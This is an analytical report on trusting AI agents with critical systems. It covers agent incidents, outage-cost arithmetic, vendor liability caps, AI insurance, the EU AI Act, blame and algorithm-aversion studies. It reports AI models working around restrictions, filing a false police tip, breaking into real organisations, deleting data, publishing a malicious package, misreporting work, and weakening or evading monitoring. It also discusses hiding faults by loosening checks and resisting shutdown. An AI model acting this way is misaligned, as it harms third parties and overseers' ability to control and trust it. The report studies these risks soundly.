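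One case shows how an instruction can fail. On 18 July, in an automated exercise, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performing them. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

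Anthropic had told its Claude model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model followed the wording of most of the list but not its purpose, whereas a person would have understood that the list also ruled out lying to homicide detectives.

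The police learned of the tip on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, when Anthropic told them. They found it in their records, marked as spam by the website, and established that it had never reached investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that most of the behaviours it reported were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this less likely. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

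Persistence is useful in an agent that repairs networks, because the first attempt at a fix often fails. It becomes dangerous when the obstacle is a restriction. Suppose the telephone company tells its agent to restore service in one region without restarting the core routers. If a firewall is blocking the traffic, the agent might switch it off, which its instructions did not forbid. Service would return, and the morning report would list the repair as a success.

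Customers are right to distrust broad instructions, because even a long list of prohibitions covers only the dangers its author thought of. A list of permitted actions is safer when incomplete, since anything the author forgot stays forbidden, but it also prevents the agent from handling some real faults.

### What testing missed

Customers cannot rely on tests to find all such behaviour in advance. Model developers, like many businesses in VentureBeat's survey, have seen failures that their tests missed. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

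All four incidents began as security exercises. An outside partner had built a fictional target for each one, and the model's task was to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration mistake.

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. It downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

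These cases also show how poor visibility can lead to mistakes. Anthropic's staff believed the exercises were sealed off and had told the models so. The models had plenty of evidence that the systems were real and could have corrected the error, but they handled that evidence badly. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but carried on, reasoning that a target must be part of the task if it had the right name and could be reached from the exercise. An agent on a telephone network could make the same mistake with another operator's router, or with a live database with a name similar to a test copy's.

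Anthropic reran parts of the exercises with altered evidence to see what would have stopped the models. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. Stronger hints that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clear labels on systems and explicit limits of authority may therefore help with some models and have little effect on others.

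Anthropic also had to correct its own interpretation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones. By September it considered that interpretation too generous, because it had relied on the models' written reasoning, which further experiments suggested was biased towards finishing the task. A model's account of its own motives is harder to check than the fact that Replit's agent misreported, which Lemkin could check himself, and this is true even for the company that trained the model. Developers have also reported agents that weakened the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour.

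How much of this applies to a customer's network is debatable. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack, and notes that its released products have safeguards that these test versions lacked. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but many of those transcripts came from runs without internet access, so the search does not establish a failure rate. Newer models also did better in a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 exercise, taking a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

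However, the Medicare agent had no instruction to attack anything. The 30 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in the reconstruction. They might behave better on a live system, or they might again mistake a live system for a simulated one. If a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in production than they would be for a pump or a circuit breaker.

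Anthropic had never run an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted bounds. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain. Sharma and Pursiainen give a general reason to expect such gaps. A system built on past data may behave unpredictably in conditions the data did not contain. It may fail to act, repeat an earlier response that no longer fits, or act erratically. Small faults can then spread through closely connected infrastructure, often via electricity and communications networks.

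Al-Refai and colleagues describe a partial answer from automated vehicle engineering. The maker defines the conditions in which the system is fit to operate, and the system must detect when it is outside them and switch to a safe fallback. A network agent, for example, might hand over to an engineer if more than one region fails at once. The method depends on the system recognising that a situation is unfamiliar, and a cascading failure can at first look like several ordinary ones.

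### What a rare error costs

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a year on a company's systems, and each saves $100 compared with having an engineer do the work. The agent is right 99.9 percent of the time, so it makes ten mistakes a year. Nine cost $5,000 each to fix, and the tenth causes an outage that costs $2 million. The company saves $1 million but loses $2,045,000, so it ends the year $1,045,000 worse off than if engineers had done the work without those mistakes.

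These numbers are invented, but the outage is not unusually expensive. Donnellan and colleagues report on the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, in which 77 data centre operators who had suffered a significant or worse outage estimated the cost of their most damaging one. Of these, 19 percent put it above $1 million and another 52 percent put it between $100,000 and $1 million.

Now add a check that stops some of the outages before they happen, without catching any of the cheaper errors.

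| Share of outages the check stops | Expected cost of outages per year | Cost of other errors | Result for the company, before the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000 | $45,000 | Loss of $1,045,000 |
| 50% | $1,000,000 | $45,000 | Loss of $45,000 |
| 80% | $400,000 | $45,000 | Gain of $555,000 |

If *c* is the share of outages stopped, the yearly result is $955,000 − $2,000,000 × (1 − *c*). The company breaks even when the check stops just over 52 percent of outages. At 80 percent, it could spend up to $55.50 on checking each action and still break even. It could spend far more per check if it examined only the few kinds of action that can cause an outage.

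The company could also look for a more accurate agent. If the mix of cheap and expensive errors stays the same, the average error costs $204,500, and the agent breaks even at about one error in 2,045 actions, or 99.95 percent accuracy. The improvement from 99.9 percent would hardly show on a vendor's chart, but it is worth more than $1 million a year here. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use to customers unless they also know what share of the errors are expensive.

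Experience can also mislead the company. At 10,000 actions a year, an outage rate of one in 10,000 means one outage a year on average, but if outages are independent, about 37 percent of years will have none. A company that tries the agent in one of those years will record a profit of about $955,000 and may conclude that the sceptics were wrong. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, it would need to see about 30,000 actions without an outage, which would take three years. By then the vendor will probably have replaced the underlying model several times, and results from earlier models are only partial evidence about the current one.

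Assuming that outages are independent is optimistic. Al-Refai and colleagues warn that when several agents work together, one agent can pass a small mistake to the others as fact. A single flaw may also affect every device of one type, causing errors at the same time.

### People cause outages too

This leaves out the engineers' own mistakes, and the human errors at Rogers and Optus did far more harm than any agent incident described here. In the 2026 Uptime survey, 89 percent of operators who had suffered an impactful incident said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it, up from 80 percent in 2024. Uptime estimated in 2022 that human error plays some part in two thirds to four fifths of outages.

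Neither figure is a human error rate. Better management might mean replacing an old battery sooner, and 56 percent of the operators named a power problem as the primary cause of their most recent impactful outage. More importantly, both figures measure the share of outages that involved people. A customer choosing between an engineer and an agent needs to know what share of each one's changes lead to an outage. If people make nearly all the changes, they will cause nearly all the outages that come from changes, however careful they are.

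The survey allows a rough estimate of how often very expensive outages happen now. Donnellan and colleagues found that 47 percent of organisations had had an impactful outage in the past three years, and that 27 percent of those rated their worst one as significant, serious or severe. If 19 percent of that group lost more than $1 million, then about 2.4 percent of all the organisations had such an outage in three years, or roughly 1 in 125 each year. The 19 percent figure is based on only 77 answers, and the survey counts only each organisation's worst outage. Even so, the imaginary agent, with a $2 million outage every year, performs far worse than the people and older automation that run data centres today. It is unknown whether a real agent would.

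The calculation changes if the engineers are less reliable than this. The agent's $1 million saving covers half the cost of a $2 million outage, so if the agent and the engineers make the same number of cheap errors, the agent is worth having as long as it causes no more than one additional outage every two years. At a company whose engineers already bring the network down every second year, an agent that did so every year would break even. However, customers would lose service twice as often and might not consider the two equivalent.

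The comparison should also include the cost of delay. If each minute of the 2 a.m. fault costs $1,000, the 39 minutes the agent saves over the engineer are worth $39,000, or $1.95 million over fifty such nights a year. Including this amount turns the loss of $1,045,000 into a gain of $905,000, even with no check on the agent. A company that makes the agent wait for the engineer on those nights gives up most of that money.

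Emergencies also impair human judgement. Sharma and Pursiainen, who generally favour human control of high-consequence decisions, accept that stress and information overload make people misjudge more often and narrow their attention. People's advantage over AI agents is in interpreting unfamiliar situations and improvising, but a tired engineer may not manage to do either.

A fair comparison of agents and engineers would cover the same kinds of change. Malik's agents leave unfamiliar faults to engineers, so a simple comparison of success rates would make the agents look better than they are. Both would also need the same safeguards, because the results aren't comparable if engineers must test a change in a laboratory and have a colleague review it while an agent skips both steps. The comparison would count failures to act as well as wrong actions, and weigh each failure by the harm it causes.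 It would also account for the fact that copies of the same agent may make the same mistake on hundreds of networks in the same week, while an engineer who misunderstands a router setting makes the error on one company's network.

Published evidence falls far short of this. Malik gives an error rate for the cloud provider's agents but not for the engineers they replaced. A company that keeps good records of its changes can calculate the human error rate itself. This is easiest before the company deploys the agent, while people still handle both easy and hard cases.

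## Who pays and who is blamed when the agent is wrong?

A company can have good reason to refuse an agent even when the evidence shows that it makes fewer mistakes than the company's engineers, because error rates don't show who will bear the losses. When an agent breaks a critical system, the company that deployed it usually bears most of the loss, and the employee who approved or supervised the action may get much of the blame. The agent itself loses nothing, and the firm that made the underlying model has typically limited its share of the loss by contract.

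DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that delegating to an agent is different from delegating to a person because the agent doesn't bear the consequences of its mistakes. In one example, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation and could get it to finish by loosening an accuracy check, which would hide the fault. A scientist tempted by the same shortcut knows that it could damage their career. An agent has no career, so that risk cannot affect its choice. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but the consequences fall on them and their institution.

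This does not show that agents are less reliable than people, and DeBardeleben does not claim that it does. If a company has measured an agent's error rate over thousands of similar repairs, that rate already includes any effect of the agent not fearing punishment. The argument is stronger in unfamiliar situations, where there is no record and a company trusts an engineer partly because the engineer has something to lose. Giving agents something to lose would not clearly be an improvement. DeBardeleben warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its faults or resist being shut down.

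### What the model maker's contract covers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, limit what a customer can expect to recover. Anthropic provides its models "as is" and does not promise that their outputs will be accurate or error-free. Neither side owes the other for lost profits, revenue, production or data. Any remaining liability is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. These limits apply even to negligence, as far as the law allows.

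Suppose the telephone company pays $200,000 a year for a model, and an agent built on it causes an outage that costs $300,000 in repairs and $1.7 million in lost revenue. The company cannot claim the lost revenue. It can claim at most $200,000 towards the repairs, and only if it can show that Anthropic is liable despite the disclaimer. It therefore bears at least $1.8 million of the $2 million loss, or 90 percent. Because the cap depends on the fees, the company could recover even less for the same outage if it used a cheaper model.

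Anthropic promises to defend customers only against outsiders' intellectual property claims, and the cap does not apply to that promise. If a family sued the telephone company over a failed emergency call, the company would have to defend itself. The terms also make the customer responsible for judging "where human review is appropriate", so letting the agent make the 2 a.m. change without approval would have been the telephone company's decision.

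Many agents come from vendors that build on another company's model. If that model is Anthropic's, the vendor is Anthropic's customer, and the same limits apply to what it can recover. A vendor that promised the telephone company $1 million for an outage might have to pay nearly all of it itself, which gives it a reason to copy the model maker's cap into its own contracts. Large buyers may be able to negotiate better terms, since the standard ones can change if both sides sign.

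There is a reasonable case for dividing the risk this way, because the customer decides which systems the agent can access, and the model maker may not know whether its model is being used to draft emails or to reconfigure core routers. But the customer cannot inspect or retrain the model, so the contract also leaves the customer with losses from flaws that only the maker could find, and that even the maker's audits can miss.

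### Whether insurance fills the gap

A company can try to pass the rest of the loss to an insurer. Ordinary business policies seldom mentioned AI until recently, so there was some doubt about whether they covered an agent's mistakes. Some insurers have begun to exclude them explicitly. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims related to AI, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

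Insurers have particular reason to fear many claims at once. They can pay for one very large outage with the premiums of unaffected clients. If copies of one model fail at many companies at the same time, there may be too few unaffected clients to cover the claims.

An insurance exclusion for AI can make a more reliable agent the worse choice for the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers cause a $2 million outage once in ten years and that insurance pays everything above the first $100,000. The company's expected loss is $10,000 a year. An agent might cause the same outage only once in twenty years, but if the policy excludes AI, the company bears the full $2 million each time, and its expected loss rises to $100,000 a year. A finance director may therefore refuse the agent without doubting how well it works.

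Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London started offering cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. This suits a customer whose agent deteriorates, but it may be little help with the agent from the earlier arithmetic, which causes its yearly outage while performing as expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, insures agents specifically and combines the insurance with an audit. Customers need to know what event triggers payment under either policy, because "AI insurance" can mean cover for a decline in accuracy, for lawsuits by third parties or for the customer's own lost revenue.

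### What the law requires of the deployer

According to Sharma and Pursiainen's summary of the European Union's AI Act, AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one whose failure may endanger health, safety or property. An agent that controls the pressure in a gas network would probably qualify, while one that maintains a retailer's production database probably would not.

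The Act does not forbid such a system to act alone, but it requires a design that lets people oversee the system and, where relevant, built-in limits that the system cannot override. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so appointing someone who cannot stop the agent is not enough.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Other laws on safety and network security still bind the operator of a power grid.

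The United States has relied more on guidance. In December 2025 its cyber security agency, CISA, and partner agencies in Australia and other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as pumping in a water plant. Under the guidance, operators should keep people responsible for safety and make sure equipment can fail safely if the AI goes wrong. The guidance is not binding, but after an accident a court or insurer might ask why a company ignored it.

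Sharma and Pursiainen warn that handing operational decisions to autonomous systems makes it less clear whether designers, operators or owners are responsible. The oversight rules reduce this uncertainty by assigning duties to the deployer and to specific people who work there. Those people may reasonably ask what will happen to them if the agent fails on their shift.

### Why experienced staff may refuse

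In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury (2022) studied 154 IT support staff, whose work resembles the on-call engineer's, as they tried out a new tool at a large Indian technology company. The tool read a request for help, suggested the most likely of about 7,000 standard repair procedures, and carried out whichever one the worker chose. Its top suggestion was right about 90 percent of the time, though nobody told the staff this. Most of them had four problems to solve by hand and slightly changed versions of the same four to solve with the tool.

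Only staff with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. The least experienced did worse with it, and the most experienced did about the same with or without it. Both of these groups often set a problem aside for manual repair even though the tool had suggested the right procedure.

Inexperienced staff and the most experienced staff seem to have set problems aside for different reasons. Inexperienced staff set aside hard problems, which took their colleagues about nine minutes longer to solve than the problems the inexperienced staff attempted. The most experienced staff set aside problems that were no harder than the rest. When they attempted a problem with the tool, they tended to succeed more often than anyone else. This suggests that they could use the tool but did not want to.

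In interviews, senior staff said they had to consider what would happen if the procedure brought down an important server. "An inexperienced employee will never think like that," one said. Allen and Choudhury conclude that these workers rejected good advice because they felt accountable and were confident in their own knowledge.

The evidence that accountability explains this pattern is weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself. The experiment did not vary how accountable people were, so that explanation rests on what some participants said afterwards. The tool also showed a short label for each procedure but not its steps, and one in ten of its top suggestions was wrong. A senior engineer may therefore be right to decline to run an unseen procedure on a live server. Irlenbusch similarly suggests that the result may be a rational response by experts who bear the responsibility without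 fully controlling or understanding the system.

### Why others hand over too much

Fear of blame can also make people delegate more. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, asked 149 people in Germany to solve ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another person's pay. For about half the participants, the substitute was another participant. For the rest, it was an algorithm designed to perform exactly as well as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

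After a bad result, people treated decision-makers who had delegated to the algorithm more kindly than those who had used their own answers. The difference was about 44 cents and statistically significant. For delegating to a person, the difference was only about 10 cents and could easily have been chance. But Feier and colleagues tested the two differences separately and did not report a test comparing them, so the evidence that the algorithm gave more protection than a person is suggestive at best.

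Participants did not clearly take advantage of this leniency. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56 percent did so, compared with 46 percent of those who could delegate to a person. A gap this size could be due to chance in such a small sample. Participants' choices depended mainly on how many puzzles they thought they had got wrong, which is a sensible reason to delegate.

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) found a clearer preference for machines in two experiments with 5,639 people. Participants chose between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin supplements for seven children. They could also delegate the choice. In the first experiment, 17 percent delegated when the choice would go to an AI and about 7 percent when it would go to another person. In the second, which had a larger and more representative sample, the figures were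 28 and 18 percent.

To find out why, Hüholt and Szech told some participants in the second experiment that the donation was hypothetical. When the money was real, 30 percent delegated to the AI, compared with 26 percent when it was hypothetical, and 16 percent delegated to a person, compared with 21 percent. People who could delegate to the AI also rated its ability to make such decisions slightly higher when the money was real. The researchers think people wanted to avoid the responsibility and persuaded themselves that the AI was good enough to decide for them.

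Participants' own explanations fit this less well. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who chose the AI said it would make a better decision, and only 19 percent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 44 percent gave responsibility as a reason. People may avoid responsibility without admitting or noticing it, but some probably did think the AI would choose better. Most participants made the decision themselves. Participants also had no job to lose and knew they would never learn the outcome if they delegated, whereas the engineer will know within minutes whether the network is down.

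Delegation can also protect managers from blame when they want results without asking how the agent gets them. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people cheated more when a machine acted for them. Over 80 percent cheated when they could simply set the machine a goal, while cheating was less common when they had to give it explicit rules. Goals such as "minimise downtime" are a normal way to instruct an agent, and an executive who sets one can benefit from risky shortcuts without ordering them.

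### How one concern produces both errors

Fear of blame can lead to either mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer's own work causes an outage once in 1,000 changes and the agent's once in 2,000. Other things being equal, the company should prefer the agent. But an engineer who thinks only of their own position will also consider how much they would be blamed in each case.

Suppose an engineer causes one outage per 1,000 changes by hand, and an agent would cause half as many. If approving a bad change by the agent brings three times as much blame as making one by hand, the engineer can expect 1.5 units of blame per 1,000 changes with the agent and 1 without it, and so refuses to use the agent. If a failure by the agent brings only a third as much blame, the engineer is better off with any agent that causes fewer than three outages per 1,000 changes, including agents much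 worse than the engineer. The engineer's interests match the company's at every error rate only if the blame is the same in both cases.

How much blame people expect probably depends on their role. The support staff in India had to choose a procedure and set it running, so they could not easily say that the tool had acted without them, whereas Feier's participants handed the task over completely. Evidence on advice also suggests that using a machine protects people less from blame when they keep the final decision. Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, found that people punished selfish decisions equally whether the advice had come from an AI or a person, but saw the decision-maker as more responsible when it had come from an AI.

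An engineer who approves the agent's plan at 2 a.m. is acting more like someone taking advice than someone delegating. The executive who bought the agent is less directly involved and could blame the vendor, the model or the engineer's approval. The same company may therefore have executives who are too willing to use an agent and engineers who are too reluctant. Riverbed found that specialists wanted more supervision than leaders did, which is consistent with this, but its published results don't cover blame.

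### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator can be blamed for an automated system's failure that they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

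An often-cited example is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and brought no criminal charges against Uber. The example is imperfect because the driver had been looking at a phone and might otherwise have been able to stop the car. But the driver's job was to watch a machine that nearly always drove well, and people find it hard to stay alert while doing that.

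Studies of public opinion do not consistently support Elish's argument. Feier and colleagues cite research in which people assigned less fault to humans who monitored an AI than to humans who worked alone. But these were members of the public judging imagined or staged cases, and an employer explaining an outage to a regulator has a stronger motive to find someone to blame.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how supervisors see their own responsibility. 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to choose an action in each. The screen always showed six actions, but for some participants an AI had blocked all but four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, the AI never blocked the correct action. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure.

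Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also made better decisions, because the AI had left them only the right action. They could still refuse to act, but did so in only about 3 percent of their decisions. For most of them, refusing was not much of a choice, because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

This supports one part of Elish's argument, that a person can be the supervisor without feeling in control. Faas and colleagues asked participants only for their own judgements, so the study does not test whether others would blame that person anyway. The participants were also not trained operators, and nobody's job or safety was at risk.

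More troubling, people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, even though none of them could have prevented the final crash. Some may have been thinking of earlier crashes they caused by choosing badly. Still, a little choice can apparently be enough to make people accept responsibility, even without real control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering supervisors choices that make no difference.

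An on-call engineer may have only two buttons, "approve" and "reject", when rejecting the agent's plan would leave a region without telephones for another forty minutes. The engineer will be under great pressure to approve, and their name will then be on the change. If they have not had the time or information to check the plan, and do not know whether the company will blame them for a failure, they have good reason to object to the arrangement. A lower error rate would make failures rarer but would not change who is blamed for them.

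## Which reasons for distrust are biases?

Distrust of an agent is a bias when it makes a customer prefer people who do no better, and the customer has no other good reason for the preference. Researchers call this bias algorithm aversion, and have studied it mostly by asking volunteers to choose between a person's predictions and a computer's. They found that people often judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's, overrate their own skill and dislike giving up decisions. But they have not found a general dislike of machines, and in some experiments people preferred the machine.

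### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes the best-known experiments. In the first, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer. They read real applicants' test scores, interview ratings and other details, and predicted each applicant's eventual success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model built from past students' records made predictions from the same information.

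The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned after each how far off they were. Another watched the model make 15 predictions and learned how far off it was. A third group made their own predictions and saw the model's beside them, and the last group had no practice. Before making predictions for ten new applicants, everyone had to choose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for all ten. They earned a dollar for each counted prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

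In every group, participants would have done better on average by choosing the model. Its predictions were off by an average of 22 percentiles and theirs by 27, so choosing the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for choosing their own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it. The paper's test statistics imply that seeing both sets of predictions lowered the share of people who chose the model by roughly 40 percentage points, compared with not seeing the model's predictions.

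The effect was smaller when the model outperformed people by a wider margin. In a later study, 1,036 people recruited online ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. By the same calculation, seeing both forecasters perform lowered the share of people who chose the model by about 15 percentage points. Across all five studies in the paper, 83 percent of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the smaller studies that difference could have been due to chance.

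People's aversion to an AI seems to go away when the AI is accurate enough compared with a human. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a later set of experiments on similar tasks, gave participants information about the past errors of both. The aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller or the human's became larger.

### Less patience with a machine's mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues attribute their findings to people losing confidence in a machine faster than in a person after the same mistake. In all four studies that varied what people saw, watching the model perform lowered their confidence in it. Watching the human perform lowered confidence in that person in only one of the four, even though the human made larger mistakes.

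Some of the lost confidence was reasonable. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only about 6 correctly. People who had watched it expected 15, which was still far too high. People also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 17 states exactly right without practice and 8 after practice, when they actually got about 2. On this measure, experience cut people's expectations of both the model and themselves by about half.

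Participants went wrong when they compared the model with the human. After watching the model, they were on average about as confident in it as in the human, and most of those who rated the two equally still bet on the human. Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst now works, describes a related study in which people learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal, then kept their own forecasts even though they believed the algorithm's would be better. They judged the algorithm against their goal, when it would have been more useful to compare it with their own performance.

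A telephone company can easily make the same mistake by requiring an agent to get 99.99 percent of repairs right without ever measuring how often its engineers do. If the agent gets 99.9 percent right and the engineers 99.8 percent on the same faults, and their failures have similar consequences, then rejecting the agent for missing the target leads to twice as many bad repairs as using it.

### The chance of being exactly right

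Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) propose a different mechanism in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, based on nine studies with 4,820 participants. They argue that the difference between a perfect prediction and one that is off by two feels larger than the difference between one that is off by ten and one that is off by twelve. Someone who feels this way will accept some very bad predictions for a better chance of a perfect one.

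Suppose an algorithm is always off by 4, while an expert is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The algorithm is more accurate, with an average error of 4 compared with the expert's 5. But if people's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the algorithm causes 2 units of displeasure each time and the expert only about 1.6 on average, so people would be more satisfied with the expert.

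One of the experiments varied how predictable the task was, according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but in less predictable tasks even the best strategy is seldom exactly right. As the task became less predictable, more people chose their own predictions over the algorithm's, including people who recognised that the algorithm was better on average. In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) found the same preference for exactly right predictions in 16 further studies. For example, when people make predictions themselves, they tend to name the single most likely outcome, even if another answer would give a lower average error.

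This mechanism cannot fully explain the 2015 results. In the large airline study, every group thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Even among people who expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would, 55 percent of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63 percent of those who had not. Judging a machine's errors harshly and wanting a perfect answer therefore seem to be separate causes of distrust.

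The preference for exactness could also make customers trust an agent too much. In the forecasting tasks, the algorithm was consistent and the human was the riskier choice. An agent that makes 9,999 perfect repairs and then brings down the national network has the opposite pattern. A manager who mainly notices how often its repairs are exactly right will overrate it.

### Overconfidence in one's own skill

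People may also reject an algorithm because they think they are better at the task than they are. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, tested this with 754 people in the role of managers. Each manager saw the results of 20 workers, then chose one worker to hire from each of 20 pairs of other workers. Managers earned £2 if the better worker was hired in one randomly selected pair. They could then hand the choices over to an algorithm trained on the results of at least 200 workers.

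The algorithm chose the better worker 67 percent of the time and the managers 56 percent, but only 34 percent of the managers delegated to it. In a second group, managers first learned how many of their own choices had been right, and 50 percent delegated. The increase came from managers who stood to gain by delegating, so the feedback improved their decisions rather than simply making everyone more willing to use the algorithm.

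Showing a third group of managers the algorithm's formula made no significant difference. A vendor that responds to distrust with a technical explanation may therefore be addressing the wrong concern. The managers needed to know how often they themselves were wrong, and a company can learn that only from its own records.

### Reluctance to hand over to anyone

People who choose to do a task themselves rather than delegate it to a machine may dislike machines, or they may dislike delegating. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) separated these explanations in laboratory experiments on hiring and forecasting by asking the same participants how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. Participants used both too little, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but were more willing to delegate to the AI than to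 the human.

Much apparent distrust of AI may therefore be a wish to make one's own decisions, but that cannot explain all of it. In one of the 2015 studies, people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so they gave up the decision either way, yet seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. Comparing the separate studies, Dietvorst and colleagues also noticed that people chose the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's predictions than when it was their own, which fits both overconfidence and a wish for control.

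The first American astronauts were experts who showed this reluctance. Collins's *Algorithm aversion* describes how these former test pilots objected to being passengers in a capsule that mostly flew itself, and won some manual controls. On one flight, Scott Carpenter left the manual and automatic systems running together for ten minutes, ran out of fuel during re-entry and landed 250 miles from the target. However, a year later Gordon Cooper had to steer through re-entry by hand because the automatic system had failed.

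Wanting control is thus not always a bias, because control can be worth having even when the machine normally decides better. It becomes a bias when people keep a decision even though the machine would make it better, they would not be blamed for delegating it, and they could take it back if something went wrong. Irlenbusch cites earlier work by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf in which feedback on performance made people rely more on AI but seldom removed their desire for personal control.

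### Do higher stakes make the bias worse?

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) found that 143 German students were more likely to reject a better-performing algorithm when more was at stake. Each student imagined running a business that offered one of six services, and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry it out. The algorithm succeeded 70 percent of the time and the experts 60 percent, and the student earned €4 for a success. A draw from a pack of cards with those odds decided the result, so the algorithm was always the better choice.

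Overall, 39 percent of the students chose the human experts. The share was 49 percent among those deciding about driving passengers, reading medical scans or assessing criminal cases, and 29 percent among those deciding about matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather.

The size of the stakes cannot justify this difference, because aversion was most common where it would increase the expected loss the most. If a failure costs the business an amount *L*, choosing the experts raises the expected loss from 0.3*L* to 0.4*L*. That is an extra €100 if a failure costs €1,000, and €1 million if it costs €10 million.

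But the services differed in more than their stakes. Students knew that computers already forecast the weather well, while self-driving cars were less proven, and they may have based their answers partly on that knowledge instead of the stated odds. For some services, the odds were also hard to believe, since a chauffeur who failed on four trips in ten would not stay in business.

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) removed most of this problem in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* by describing the same business decision to 150 students and changing only the consequences. The odds were again 70 and 60 percent. The share who followed a human consultant instead of the computer program was 17 percent when the decision hardly mattered and 31 percent when failure could destroy the company. This difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance,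 and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 27 points. Together, the two experiments make it likely that high stakes increase aversion, but the size of the increase remains very uncertain.

This matters for critical systems, where every decision to use an agent has high stakes. It also makes survey results harder to interpret. In the Uptime Institute's surveys, data centre operators were far more willing to let AI sort alarms than to let it reconfigure equipment. Some of that gap is sensible, because a bad configuration does more damage than a badly sorted alarm, but some may be the reaction these students had even when the odds clearly favoured the algorithm. A survey cannot separate the two.

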